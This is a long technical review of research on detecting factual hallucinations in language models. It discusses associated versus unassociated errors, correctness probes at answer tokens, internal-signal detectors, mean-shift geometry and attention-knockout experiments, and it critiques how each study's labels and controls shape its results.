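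To measure how much an answer depends on the subject, the team blocked attention from the subject tokens and compared the model's output probabilities before and after. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which covers the whole distribution and not just the probability of the original answer. If $P$ is the distribution before the block, $Q$ the distribution after it, and $M$ their average, the standard definition is

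$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

where the sums run over all possible next tokens $w$. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common.

Suppose a model completes sentences about the fathers of two people, and only three names are possible. After attention from the question is blocked, the model makes the same generic guess in both cases.

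| | Robert | James | John | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A, before the block | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | |
| Person A, after the block | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Person B, before the block | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | |
| Person B, after the block | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.03 |

The probability of "Robert" falls by 75% for person A and by 50% for person B, but the divergence is about eight times larger for person A. A confident answer that disappears under the block scores much higher than an uncertain one, so the measure used in the results below partly reflects how confident the model was before the block.

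The team then used the mean divergence of the correct answers as a threshold for the wrong ones. They call a wrong answer above the threshold an associated hallucination, and any other wrong answer an unassociated hallucination. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors depended on the subject more than the average correct answer did. Mistral's counts were similar, at 3,354, 1,284 and 7,655.

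### How associated hallucinations resemble correct answers

Cheang and colleagues compared the three groups layer by layer using three interventions. They corrupted the hidden states at the subject tokens, blocked attention from the subject to the last token in windows of five layers, and corrupted the hidden state at the last token. They plotted the resulting divergences as heatmaps, with darker colours for larger changes in the output.

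For LLaMA-3-8B, the heatmaps for correct answers and associated hallucinations look much alike, and the same interventions strongly affect both. All three interventions have substantially weaker effects on unassociated hallucinations. The team concludes that associated hallucinations come from the same recall process as correct answers.

The hidden states show the same pattern. At the subject tokens, the vectors for associated hallucinations are about as long as those for correct answers, while those for unassociated hallucinations are up to about 5% shorter in the middle layers. At the last token, the states within each group start with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). By layer 25, the similarity has fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations. When little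 information arrives from the subject, the states still mainly reflect the wording that the prompts share.

The team also used the silhouette coefficient to measure how cleanly the groups separate. It approaches 1 for compact, well-separated groups and is near 0 for overlapping groups. In LLaMA-3-8B, the coefficient was 0.397 between correct answers and unassociated hallucinations, but 0.002 between correct answers and associated hallucinations.

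Subject popularity explains part of this pattern. The team sorted subjects into three bins by monthly Wikipedia page views, the measure Mallen and colleagues used for PopQA. The table shows how LLaMA-3-8B's answers divide in the lowest and highest bins.

| Popularity of the subject | Correct | Associated hallucination | Unassociated hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest bin | 5% | 1% | 94% |
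| Highest bin | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Correct answers and associated hallucinations both become more common as subjects become better known. Associated hallucinations make up 29% of errors (14 of every 48) in the highest popularity bin, compared with about 1% in the lowest. If unassociated hallucinations are left out, they make up 21% of the remaining answers (14 of every 66) in the highest bin and about one in six in the lowest, although rounding makes that last figure rough. So a subject's popularity helps predict whether the model will use knowledge about the subject, but it may not help much in predicting whether that knowledge will produce the right answer. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, associated hallucinations will make up more than the overall 16% of the errors they see.

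### Detection and refusal

Cheang and colleagues next tested whether detectors could distinguish each kind of hallucination from correct answers. For each kind, they trained the detectors on 1,000 hallucinations and 1,000 correct answers, tested them on 200 of each, and repeated this with five random splits. Three detectors are probes on internal signals: the hidden state at the last subject token, the attention weights from the last token to the subject (the same input as SAT Probe), and the hidden state at the last token. The other two use only the answer's probability or the subject's popularity.

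| Detector (LLaMA-3-8B) | AUROC on associated hallucinations | AUROC on unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral shows the same gap. Its attention probe scored 0.58 on associated hallucinations and 0.87 on unassociated ones, and its last-token probe scored 0.63 and 0.92. Sampling several answers to each prompt and checking whether they agree also worked less well on associated hallucinations. In LLaMA-3-8B, this method scored 0.62 on them and 0.84 on unassociated ones, presumably because the model repeats an error that rests on a strong association.

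These results are compatible with the high scores of SAT Probe. AUROC averages over pairs of wrong and right answers, so the more common kind of error dominates it. If a single attention detector scored 0.58 on the 16% of LLaMA's errors that are associated and 0.92 on the rest, its overall score would be

$$0.16 \times 0.58 + 0.84 \times 0.92 \approx 0.87$$

This calculation is only illustrative because the two scores come from separately trained probes. But it shows that a detector can score well on a mixed dataset while doing little better than guessing on a sixth of the errors. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting results for the two kinds of error separately.

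The team also tried to train the models to refuse instead of giving a wrong answer. In one version, they paired 1,000 unassociated hallucinations with refusals and kept the original answers for 1,000 correct examples. The other version used 1,000 associated hallucinations instead. The team then tested each version on 200 new examples from each group.

After training on unassociated hallucinations, LLaMA-3-8B refused 82% of them. It refused 28% of associated hallucinations, about the same as the 29.5% rate for questions it had answered correctly, so the training did not teach it to treat associated hallucinations differently from correct answers. Training directly on associated hallucinations helped only a little, with the model refusing 33% of new associated hallucinations and 23.5% of unassociated ones.

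### How much the labels determine the results

Cheang and colleagues block attention to the subject both to define the two kinds of hallucination and to produce one of the three heatmaps. They acknowledge that they would therefore expect a strong effect of attention for associated hallucinations, but argue that the interventions on hidden states provide independent support.

That support is less independent than it looks, at least for the hidden states at the subject. Information in these states reaches the last token only through attention, so corrupting the states and blocking attention to them interfere with the same route. If blocking attention to these states barely changes the output, corrupting them will often have little effect too, although a corrupted state can also introduce misleading information.

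The intervention at the last token is less directly related to the labels, because the hidden state there combines information from the whole prompt. But the model's confidence may still connect the two. Its probabilities for unassociated hallucinations are spread over many possible answers, and such a distribution may change less under many kinds of disturbance. In the example above, this spread was enough to make person B's answer look much less dependent on the subject than person A's.

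The detection scores have a similar problem, because they partly follow from the labels. The team selected associated hallucinations to have a higher divergence than the average correct answer, and all unassociated hallucinations are at or below that average. A detector that treats weak dependence on the subject as a warning sign will therefore do badly on associated hallucinations, where the attention probe scored 0.58, and well on unassociated ones, where it scored 0.92. The labels also partly determine the scores for the answer's probability, since confident answers tend to have higher divergences.

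The last-token probe is a better test because the hidden state could contain information about correctness that is unrelated to the strength of dependence. Its score of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72) is clearly above guessing, which suggests that the hidden state contains some such information, but not much that the probe could find with 2,000 training examples. The first version of the paper, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know* (2025), claimed that the hidden states of correct answers and associated hallucinations were "indistinguishable" and that models do not encode truthfulness. The later version claims only that internal states mainly reflect recall, which fits this score better.

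Another problem is that the team did not divide the correct answers at the threshold. The threshold is the mean divergence of the correct answers, so some of them must fall below it unless all have the same divergence. Those answers are right even though, by the team's measure, they depend only weakly on the subject. In the published comparison, the team therefore compared a mixture of strongly and weakly dependent correct answers with one kind of wrong answer at a time.

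The number of correct answers above the threshold is not reported. If half of the correct answers were above it, 1,753 of the 3,159 strongly dependent answers would be correct, an accuracy of 55%, compared with 19% for the weakly dependent answers. Strong dependence would be useful evidence that an answer is right, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues found, even though nearly half of the strongly dependent answers would be wrong. Luo and colleagues also report an accuracy gap between more and less question-dependent answers, but they measure dependence by the change in a probe's prediction.

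Comparing right and wrong answers with similar divergences would show more clearly whether hidden states contain information about correctness beyond the strength of recall. The score of 0.93 for unassociated hallucinations might fall, because a probe could no longer succeed just by distinguishing strong dependence on the question from weak dependence.

The word "associated" also goes beyond what the intervention measures. A high divergence shows that the output depends on the subject's name, but not that the model learned a false association between that person and the answer. Family members often share a surname, and a name may suggest a country or a period, so a model could use the spelling of an unfamiliar name to guess the father's name. Blocking attention to the subject would change that guess too. The team excluded questions about citizenship because models can often guess the answer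 from such clues, but questions about parents and spouses still allow some guessing of this kind.

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) provides separate evidence for two internal causes of factual errors in Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J. In some cases, MLPs in the lower layers supply too little knowledge about the subject, and in others, attention heads in the upper layers fail to select the right attribute. The first resembles an unassociated hallucination, and the second could produce an associated one. This makes the general distinction between associated and unassociated hallucinations more credible, even if the mean divergence of correct answers is a somewhat arbitrary threshold for separating them.

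Some errors about familiar facts may also be easier to detect than the scores for associated hallucinations suggest. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) reports an 88% success rate for a detector based on "dynamic patterns" in the model's processing. That rate is not directly comparable with an AUROC of 0.69, and the two studies may concern different errors, because a model can produce an associated hallucination without having stored the right answer.

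The range of prompts also limits the conclusions. Cheang and colleagues had models complete unfinished sentences about four kinds of personal fact with a name or a date. The last-token probe reads the hidden state just before the model produces that completion. When a model answers an ordinary question in a full sentence, a detector can also use the hidden states at the words of the answer, including the name or date itself.

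## The correctness signal is easiest to read at the answer's own tokens

When a model answers in a full sentence, probes usually predict correctness best from the exact answer tokens, such as "Columbia" in the South Carolina example. Orgad and colleagues found this by comparing token positions from the end of the question to the end of the answer on ten datasets, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

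To find these tokens, the team first searched the model's answer for the reference answer. If it wasn't there, they asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to copy out the short answer, allowing up to five attempts, and checked that the copied words appeared in the text. They dropped questions when this failed. In a separate check on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, each of the four models extracted the exact answers from its own output, succeeding 95% to 99% of the time.

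This procedure locates most correct answers by string matching and most incorrect ones with a language model. If the two methods tend to end the answer at different words, a probe at the last exact answer token could detect that difference instead of a sign of correctness.

The table gives the AUROC of probes at four positions.

| Position of the probe | Mistral-7B-Instruct, TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA | Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | Mistral-7B, HotpotQA |
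|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Second-to-last token of the response | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The last exact answer token has the highest score in every column, but its lead over the next best position ranges from 0.09 in Mistral-7B-Instruct to 0.01 in the base version of the same model. On TriviaQA, the lowest probability the base model gave to any exact answer token predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.85, without a probe. Position affects some conclusions less than it affects the score, since Luo and colleagues found consistent trends with probes just before the exact answer, at its last token and at the end of the response.

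### Different answers to the same question

A probe at the end of the question scores 0.72 to 0.77 before the model has written anything. The hidden state there may reflect how familiar the subject is, or which answer the model is about to give. But if the model samples several answers to one question, this state is the same for all of them, so the probe must give them all the same score.

A probe at the exact answer can tell correct answers from incorrect ones to the same question. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question from Mistral-7B-Instruct and chose the one that this probe rated most likely to be correct. Accuracy improved on all three datasets they tried, including TriviaQA. It rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions, including those to which the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. The most common answer to these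 questions is wrong by definition, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. Still, a signal that only measures the difficulty of the question could not have produced this gain.

The team also trained probes to predict how a model's answers to a TriviaQA question vary. The probes identified questions to which the model gives more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but reached only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions to which it gives the same wrong answer at least half the time. This is consistent with the finding that detectors struggle with associated hallucinations, which models also tend to repeat.

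### Poor transfer between datasets

To test whether the signal is the same across datasets, Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each dataset and tested them on the others. Most AUROC scores were above 0.5, but the team counted a score of 0.3 as 0.7, because a reversed signal is still a signal, so no score could fall below 0.5. When they subtracted the score of a detector that uses only the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens, little or nothing remained for most pairs of datasets.

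Transfer worked better between tasks that need similar skills, such as TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a set of questions about film roles. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness instead of a universal one. The probes may instead learn different things from similar hidden states. *Not One Belief* (2026) points out that a probe can learn the task itself rather than reveal what the hidden states encode.

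### Four families of internal signals

Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, asked whether other internal signals add anything to hidden states. They had Qwen3.5-9B answer questions closed-book and recorded four families of signals from the single pass that produced each answer:

- Hidden states from layer 17, the layer that worked best on validation data.
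- Token probabilities, in the form of five numbers per token. These include the probability of the chosen token, the spread of the distribution and the gap between the two most likely tokens.
- Residual-stream contributions, meaning the vectors that each layer's attention and MLP add to the running sum. The team recorded the length of each vector and how far it moved the output towards the chosen token.
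- Attention between the question and the answer. For each head, the team recorded how much attention the answer tokens pay to the question and how concentrated it is, along with the matching figures for the attention that each question token receives.

The four families give $2^4 - 1 = 15$ combinations. Liu and colleagues trained a small neural network on each combination, then built a detector by adding networks one at a time for as long as the validation score improved. The closed-book detector has three networks. The first uses hidden states and attention, the second uses those two plus token probabilities, and the third uses hidden states and residual-stream contributions.

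The training data came from three multi-hop datasets, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, with 10,000 questions from each. The team held back PopQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA for testing. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, judged each answer under three sets of instructions, and the team kept only the answers where all three verdicts agreed. The team also checked 100 answers blind, and their judgments matched the labels on 98 of them.

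| Closed-book AUROC | Multi-hop test | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fused detector | 0.839 | 0.924 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| Hidden states only | 0.834 | 0.917 | 0.795 | 0.859 |
| The other three families | 0.832 | 0.900 | 0.754 | 0.825 |
| Orgad and colleagues' probe | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.749 | 0.828 |
| Best method that samples extra answers | 0.805 | 0.906 | 0.802 | 0.921 |

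Detectors trained on multi-hop questions clearly work on simpler factual ones, consistent with the transfer Orgad and colleagues saw between similar tasks. Hidden states provide most of the fused detector's performance. The other families add about 0.02 on Natural Questions and 0.01 on TriviaQA, and their gain on PopQA is too small to distinguish from chance. The fused detector's lead over the best sampling method is within the margin of error on PopQA and Natural Questions, and on TriviaQA the sampling method performs better. Qwen answers 71% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, so when its sampled answers agree with one another, they are usually right.

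### Why attention is a weak signal

Hidden states were by far the most accurate of the four families when used alone. Liu and colleagues tested how much attention added to a combined network by replacing its attention inputs with their averages. This changed 3.4% of the closed-book decisions, compared with 38.5% when the hidden states were replaced. Where replacing attention changed a decision, the original had been correct 57% of the time (95% confidence interval 43% to 71%), which is not reliably better than chance.

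Yuksekgonul and colleagues' detector, SAT Probe, did well with attention weights alone. But it measures attention only to the key words of a question, whereas Liu and colleagues' inputs summarise attention across the whole question, which may hide the few attention links that matter. SAT Probe also worked on sets of questions that all ask for the same type of fact, where attention weights are easier to compare.

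Attention may contribute a lot to the correctness signal even when the signal in the attention weights is weak. Whatever attention brings to the answer goes into the hidden state, so a detector that already has the hidden states may gain almost nothing from the weights.

### Removing the question, the answer or the passage

Liu and colleagues next set all the inputs from one part of the text to zero, retrained the detector and measured the change. They did this both closed-book and with a supporting passage from the dataset in front of the question.

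| Setting | Inputs removed | Multi-hop test | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | None | 0.839 | 0.924 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| Closed-book | Question | 0.837 | 0.920 | 0.818 | 0.882 |
| Closed-book | Answer | 0.831 | 0.911 | 0.803 | 0.842 |
| With passage | None | 0.932 | 0.948 | 0.896 | 0.930 |
| With passage | Passage | 0.927 | 0.944 | 0.883 | 0.925 |
| With passage | Question | 0.926 | 0.943 | 0.880 | 0.927 |
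| With passage | Answer | 0.919 | 0.944 | 0.884 | 0.903 |

In the closed-book setting, removing the answer lowers the detector's score the most on every dataset, while removing the question slightly raises it on two of them. But without the answer's inputs, the detector still scores 0.911 on PopQA and loses at most 0.032 on any closed-book test. Most of the information it finds at the answer must therefore also be available at the question, at least in a form that predicts correctness about as well. The table supports a weaker claim than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the detector draws "almost entirely" on the answer.

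However, the question's inputs include the attention that each question token receives from the answer tokens, so a detector without the answer's own inputs can still get some information about how the model processed the answer. The hidden states at the question tokens don't have this problem, because the causal mask prevents the answer from affecting them.

Supplying a passage raises Qwen's accuracy from 29% to 78% on the multi-hop test but lowers it from 43% to 33% on Natural Questions, where the passage often misleads it. The detector scores higher with a passage on all four tests. The answer remains the most important part on the multi-hop test and TriviaQA, but on PopQA and Natural Questions, removing any one of the three parts lowers the detector's score by about the same amount.

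Attention also becomes more useful. Replacing its inputs with averages now changes 6.5% of decisions on the multi-hop test, and the original decision was correct in 81% of those cases. This seems to be because attention indicates whether the answer appears word for word in the passage, which helps when the passage is good. When the model copied a wrong answer from the passage, the decisions that depended on attention were correct only 11% of the time on the multi-hop test, and never on Natural Questions or TriviaQA.

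When Qwen was given a passage, the best detector still included one network trained on the closed-book pass, so the model's state before it received the passage added some information. This did not hold for a second model, Gemma 4 E4B, where nine of the ten best combinations used only the pass with the passage. Hidden states were again the strongest family in Gemma. Its closed-book detector scored 0.957 on PopQA, 0.853 on Natural Questions and 0.879 on TriviaQA.

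### A shift of the mean

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) argue that the signal is mostly a difference between the average hidden states for factual and hallucinated texts. A probe's score at the answer doesn't show whether the signal takes this form. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on texts from TruthfulQA, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial, and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each text. The datasets supplied both the factual and the hallucinated examples, so the models did not write them.

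Let $\mu_0$ be the average hidden state of the factual examples and $\mu_1$ that of the hallucinated ones. The mean shift is

$$\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

and the simplest possible detector scores a hidden state $h$ by how far it lies along this direction, $\delta \cdot h$. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the nine pairs of model and dataset.

| What the classifier uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean shift only | 0.834 |
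| Mean shift and four other directions | 0.891 |
| Whole hidden state, ordinary logistic regression | 0.928 |
| Whole hidden state, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| Everything except the mean shift | 0.499 |

Lee and colleagues treat the fall to 0.499 as evidence that the mean shift is necessary, but removing the shift would have the same effect on logistic regression with any data, not only data about hallucinations. When all the weights are zero, the slope of the training loss is proportional to the difference between the two class averages. Removing $\delta$ makes the averages equal, so the slope is zero. The loss has no lower minimum, so training leaves the weights at zero and the classifier gives every example the same probability.

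The score of 0.834 is better evidence. Its advantage over guessing (0.334) is 78% of the advantage that ordinary logistic regression gets from the whole hidden state (0.428). The other directions can help even if they contain no signal of their own. Suppose one number in the hidden state equals the signal plus some noise, and another equals the noise alone. The second number is useless by itself, but subtracting it from the first recovers the signal exactly. Shrinkage linear discriminant analysis, which corrects for correlated noise in this way, reached 0.920, closing 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952.

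The direction of the shift depends on the dataset. Directions from different datasets were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12. Between two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories, the similarity was 0.85. This gives a geometric reason for the poor transfer that Orgad and colleagues found, because a probe that relies on one direction will miss a shift in another.

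The result may not apply to answers that models write themselves. In a small test on 817 TruthfulQA examples with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe trained and tested on the ready-made texts scored 0.943. When Lee and colleagues applied the mean shift from those texts to the model's own answers, the score fell to 0.477. The mean shifts for the two kinds of text were nearly perpendicular. A mean shift may still account for much of the signal in generated answers, but its direction would have to be estimated from those answers.

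### Where a signal is and where it came from

A signal found at the answer may still depend on the question. Suppose a probe at "Columbia" correctly classifies the answer. The hidden state there might reflect only the word itself and how common it is as an answer. Or attention heads might have moved the model's stored information about South Carolina to that position, and a later MLP might have encoded that "Columbia" fits. Either process could produce a high score at "Columbia" and a lower score elsewhere.

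Removing the question's inputs from a detector can't distinguish these processes, because it doesn't change the language model. When Liu and colleagues set those inputs to zero, Qwen had already processed the question with its attention intact, so the hidden states at the answer could still contain anything that attention had brought from the question. We would expect the small loss in the table whether the signal at the answer was independent of the question or the model had computed it entirely from the question. For this reason, Liu and colleagues call their map "predictive rather than mechanistic". It shows which signals carry usable evidence, but not where the model computes it.

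*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) traces what happens when a model answers a question and then states how confident it is. Blocking attention from the position of the confidence statement to the question and answer changed only about 10% of the statements, no more than a control block did. Instead, the information moved from the answer tokens to a position just after the answer in layers 22 to 28, and from there to the confidence statement in layers 30 to 36. A probe just after the answer could therefore find a confidence signal even though the information came from earlier tokens.

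Blocking the links that lead out of the answer tokens shows that information passes through them, but not how much of it came from the question. Testing that requires blocking attention from the question itself, as Luo and colleagues do.

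## Cutting question-to-answer attention under an error detector

Luo and colleagues tested whether a correctness probe depends on the question by interfering with the flow of information from the question to a finished answer and checking whether the probe's prediction changed. The number of models varied across their four experiments.

| Experiment | What changes | Models | Benchmarks | Control with random tokens |
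|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Nothing (gradients estimate the effect) | Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B | TriviaQA, Natural Questions | None |
| Attention knockout | Attention to the exact question tokens | All 12 | All four | Six base models |
| Token patching | The subject named in the question | Six base models | All four | Six base models, one kind of probe |
| Answer-only run | The question disappears | Six base models | All four | None |

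The six base models, which were not trained to follow instructions, are Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Four more are instruction-tuned versions of these, and the last two are the reasoning models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B.

The probes make many mistakes. At the last exact answer token, their AUROC in the six base models ranges from 70 (Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions) to 94 (Llama-3.2-1B on PopQA) on a 100-point scale. The experiments therefore show what the probe's prediction depends on, whether or not it is correct.

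### Two peaks in the saliency scores

The team began with gradient-based saliency, which multiplies each link's attention weight by the gradient of the probe's loss. The score is an absolute value, so a link that raises the probe's loss can score as highly as one that lowers it.

Luo and colleagues calculated two versions of this score. The direct version, $S_{E_Q \to E_A}$, covers only the links from the exact question tokens to the exact answer tokens. In the South Carolina example, these run from "capital", "South" and "Carolina" to "Columbia". The total version, $S_{E_Q \to *}$, covers the links from the same question tokens to any position. It includes the link from "Carolina" to the question mark, which could be the first step of an indirect route to "Columbia".

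Smoothed histograms of the scores have two peaks, one near zero and one much higher, for both versions in both models and on both benchmarks. The team hypothesized that the probe relies on the question for some answers and hardly at all for others.

The two peaks could also come from the loss function, which makes saliency depend on the probe's confidence as well as on the question. Saliency would then cluster near zero for answers that the probe classifies correctly and confidently, and be much higher for answers that it confidently misclassifies. With an AUROC of about 78 on TriviaQA and 70 on Natural Questions in Llama-3-8B, the probe probably misclassifies enough answers for this to matter. The saliency results justify running an intervention, which is how the team used them, but they are weak evidence for two separate mechanisms.

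### The knockout and the two labels

For a probe that reads layer $k$, the knockout rule is

$$A_\ell(i, E_Q) = 0 \quad \text{for } \ell \in \{1, \dots, k\} \text{ and } i > E_Q$$

where $E_Q$ stands for the exact question tokens and $i$ for the positions after them. In the South Carolina example, with invented probabilities and a probe that reads layer 16 at "Columbia", the procedure runs as follows.

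1. The model reads the question and its finished answer with attention intact. The probe gives a probability of 0.10 that the answer is wrong, so its verdict is "right".
2. The experimenter runs the same text again and cuts the links from "capital", "South" and "Carolina" to later positions in layers 1 to 16.
3. The same probe, without retraining, reads the new activations at "Columbia".
4. If the probability is now 0.80, the verdict has changed to "wrong", and the answer is question-anchored. If the probability is 0.15, the verdict is still "right", and the answer is answer-anchored.

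With $\hat z$ for the verdict before the block and $\tilde z$ for the verdict after it, the definition is

$$\text{label} = \begin{cases} \text{question-anchored} & \text{if } \hat z \neq \tilde z \\ \text{answer-anchored} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The label does not depend on whether either verdict is correct or on how far the probability moves. A change from 0.49 to 0.51 makes an answer question-anchored, while a change from 0.01 to 0.49 leaves it answer-anchored.

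This block is much broader than the one Geva and colleagues used, which cut links to a single position in a narrow window of layers. It starts at the first layer and applies to every later position, so information from "Carolina" can't reach "Columbia" through the question mark or the word "is". Layers above $k$ don't need to be blocked because they can't affect what the probe reads.

The rule is ambiguous in two ways. In the formula, $A$ stands for attention weights, so read literally, the rule zeroes the weights after the softmax. But Luo and colleagues cite Geva and colleagues for the method, who mask the scores before the softmax. The condition $i > E_Q$ is also unclear when the exact tokens are not next to each other. If it means "after the last exact question token", then "of" can still attend to "capital" and pass the property on to the answer. If it applies to each exact token separately,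 attention from "of" to "capital" is blocked too.

### Clues that stay open

The block covers only the words that GPT-4o marked. GPT-4o was instructed to mark one core entity and the smallest phrase that expresses the relation, leaving out modifiers. In one worked example from the instructions, "What film, in production between 2007 and 2009, is directed by James Cameron ("Titanic")?", the marked words are "James Cameron" and "film directed by". The dates and the title "Titanic" are not blocked, and a model could use them to work out that the question is about Cameron.

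For such a question, the detector's verdict may still depend on its unmarked clues even if blocking attention doesn't change the verdict. This is less likely with PopQA's short template questions, which contain little besides the subject and the property. Question length and style may therefore affect how often the verdict changes, which complicates comparisons between benchmarks.

### How far the probability moves

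Luo and colleagues plot the average change in a probability, $\Delta P$, against the layer that the probe reads, with separate curves for question-anchored and answer-anchored answers on each benchmark. The question-anchored curves show large shifts, while the answer-anchored curves stay nearly flat at all layers. The 95% confidence bands are consistent with a clear separation between the two.

The paper does not define $P$, but it describes the results as changes in "prediction probability", which suggests that $P$ is the probe's output rather than the language model's probability of writing "Columbia". It is less clear which verdict $P$ is the probability of. Suppose the block moves the probability of "wrong" from 0.10 to 0.80 for one answer and from 0.90 to 0.20 for another. Both verdicts change, but the average change in the probability of "wrong" is zero. If $P$ is instead the probability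 of the verdict the probe gave before the block, it falls from 0.90 to 0.20 in both cases, and the average change is −70 points.

The published scales run mostly or entirely below zero, so $P$ is probably the probability of the original verdict. But it could also be the probability that the answer is right, if the probe rated most question-anchored answers as right before the block. This is plausible because those answers are more accurate on average. In the first case, the block may change verdicts in both directions, while in the second it mainly lowers the probe's estimate that an answer is right.

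The team published curves without a table of values. The lowest mark on each plot's scale roughly indicates the largest average shift at any layer on any of the four benchmarks. The first column of numbers is for probes on the MLP output at the last exact answer token.

| Model | Exact question tokens blocked | Random question tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | about −60 points | about −10 points |
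| Llama-3.2-3B | about −80 | about −15 |
| Llama-3-8B | about −80 | about −15 |
| Llama-3-70B | about −80 | about −30 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | about −80 | about −15 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | about −80 | about −20 |

Some separation between the curves follows from the labels, because a changed verdict always moves the probability across 0.5, but the size of the shift does not. If $P$ is the probability of the original verdict, an average fall of 80 points requires it to start at 80% or more on average and end at 20% or less. Most of these verdicts must then have changed from fairly confident to fairly confident in the opposite direction. Answer-anchored answers could lose up to 50 points without a change of verdict, but on average they lose very little.

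The flat curve is an average, so it can still hide a lot of variation among answer-anchored answers. A small number could lose 40 points while others gain a few, and the curve would look much the same. The paper also doesn't report how many answers fall into each group, so the curves show how strongly the groups differ but not how common each is.

The curves also do not show where in the model the information moves, because each point comes from a different probe and the number of blocked layers grows with the probe's layer. For a probe at layer 5, attention is blocked in five layers, up to and including its own, and for a probe at layer 30, in thirty. A larger shift at layer 30 could mean that the question matters more to the signal there, or that blocking thirty layers disturbed the activations more. Geva and colleagues' experiment instead keeps the width of the blocked window constant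 and changes its position.

### The control with random question tokens

As a control, the team repeated the knockout with randomly chosen question tokens. If the probe's output changed merely because some attention was missing, blocking random tokens should change it about as much as blocking "South Carolina". The shifts were much smaller, and they were similar for question-anchored and answer-anchored answers.

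Luo and colleagues call these changes "negligible", which seems too strong for Llama-3-70B, where the scale extends to about −30 points. The random choice may itself be part of the reason. The question about South Carolina has eight tokens if each word and the question mark count as one, and three of them are exact question tokens. If the control picks three of the eight at random, the chance of hitting at least one exact token is

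$$1 - \binom{5}{3}\Big/\binom{8}{3} = 1 - \frac{10}{56} \approx 82\%$$

The paper does not specify whether the control excluded the exact tokens, or whether it blocked as many tokens in each question as the main experiment did. The control would overstate the effect of blocking unimportant words if it included some exact tokens, and understate it if it blocked fewer tokens. Either way, the difference between the table's two columns is large enough that the main result probably depends on the content of the exact tokens and is not just a general reaction to missing attention.

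### Swapping in the subject of another question

The next experiment, token patching, leaves all the attention links open and changes the question. The team took a question that the model had answered correctly and replaced its exact question tokens with those from another question picked at random. They report results for swapping the subject. For example, "South Carolina" might become "Georgia", so the input reads "What is the capital of Georgia?" followed by the old answer, "It is Columbia". Since that answer is now wrong, a probe that checks the answer against the question should change its prediction.

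The experiment uses only correct answers because a swap would rarely turn a wrong answer into a right one. A correct answer sometimes stays correct after the swap. For example, "red" may be the right colour for both subjects.

The outcome is the flip rate, the percentage of answers for which the probe's verdict changes. Each model's probe used the layer where it detects errors best. Question-anchored answers had much higher flip rates than answer-anchored ones across all six base models and all four benchmarks. For probes on the MLP output at the last exact answer token, the bar charts' scales run to about 80%, so flip rates in the question-anchored group are at most roughly 80%. The probe thus misses some of the new mismatches even in this group.

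The swap is a useful check on the labels because it does not remove any attention. The knockout puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, which alone could change a verdict, whereas after a swap the model processes ordinary text. Because the two interventions pick out largely the same answers, the labels are less likely to reflect only how the probe reacts to damaged activations. They could still partly reflect the probe's confidence, since a verdict close to 0.5 changes easily under any intervention.

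Swapping in a random subject can also produce a question that makes no sense. PopQA has 16 templates, so the new subject will often come from a different one, which may give a question like "What is the capital of Zijah Sokolović?" The probe might then respond to the oddness of the question rather than to the wrong answer. To rule this out, the team also swapped random tokens. Swapping the exact tokens changed the probe's prediction substantially more often than swapping random ones, for both question-anchored and answer-anchored answers.

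That control is informative but imperfect. Replacing "of" with a word from another question leaves Columbia as the right answer, as intended, but it probably also disturbs the meaning less than replacing a state with a person's name. A closer comparison would swap in only subjects of the same kind, such as other states, so that every new question made sense.

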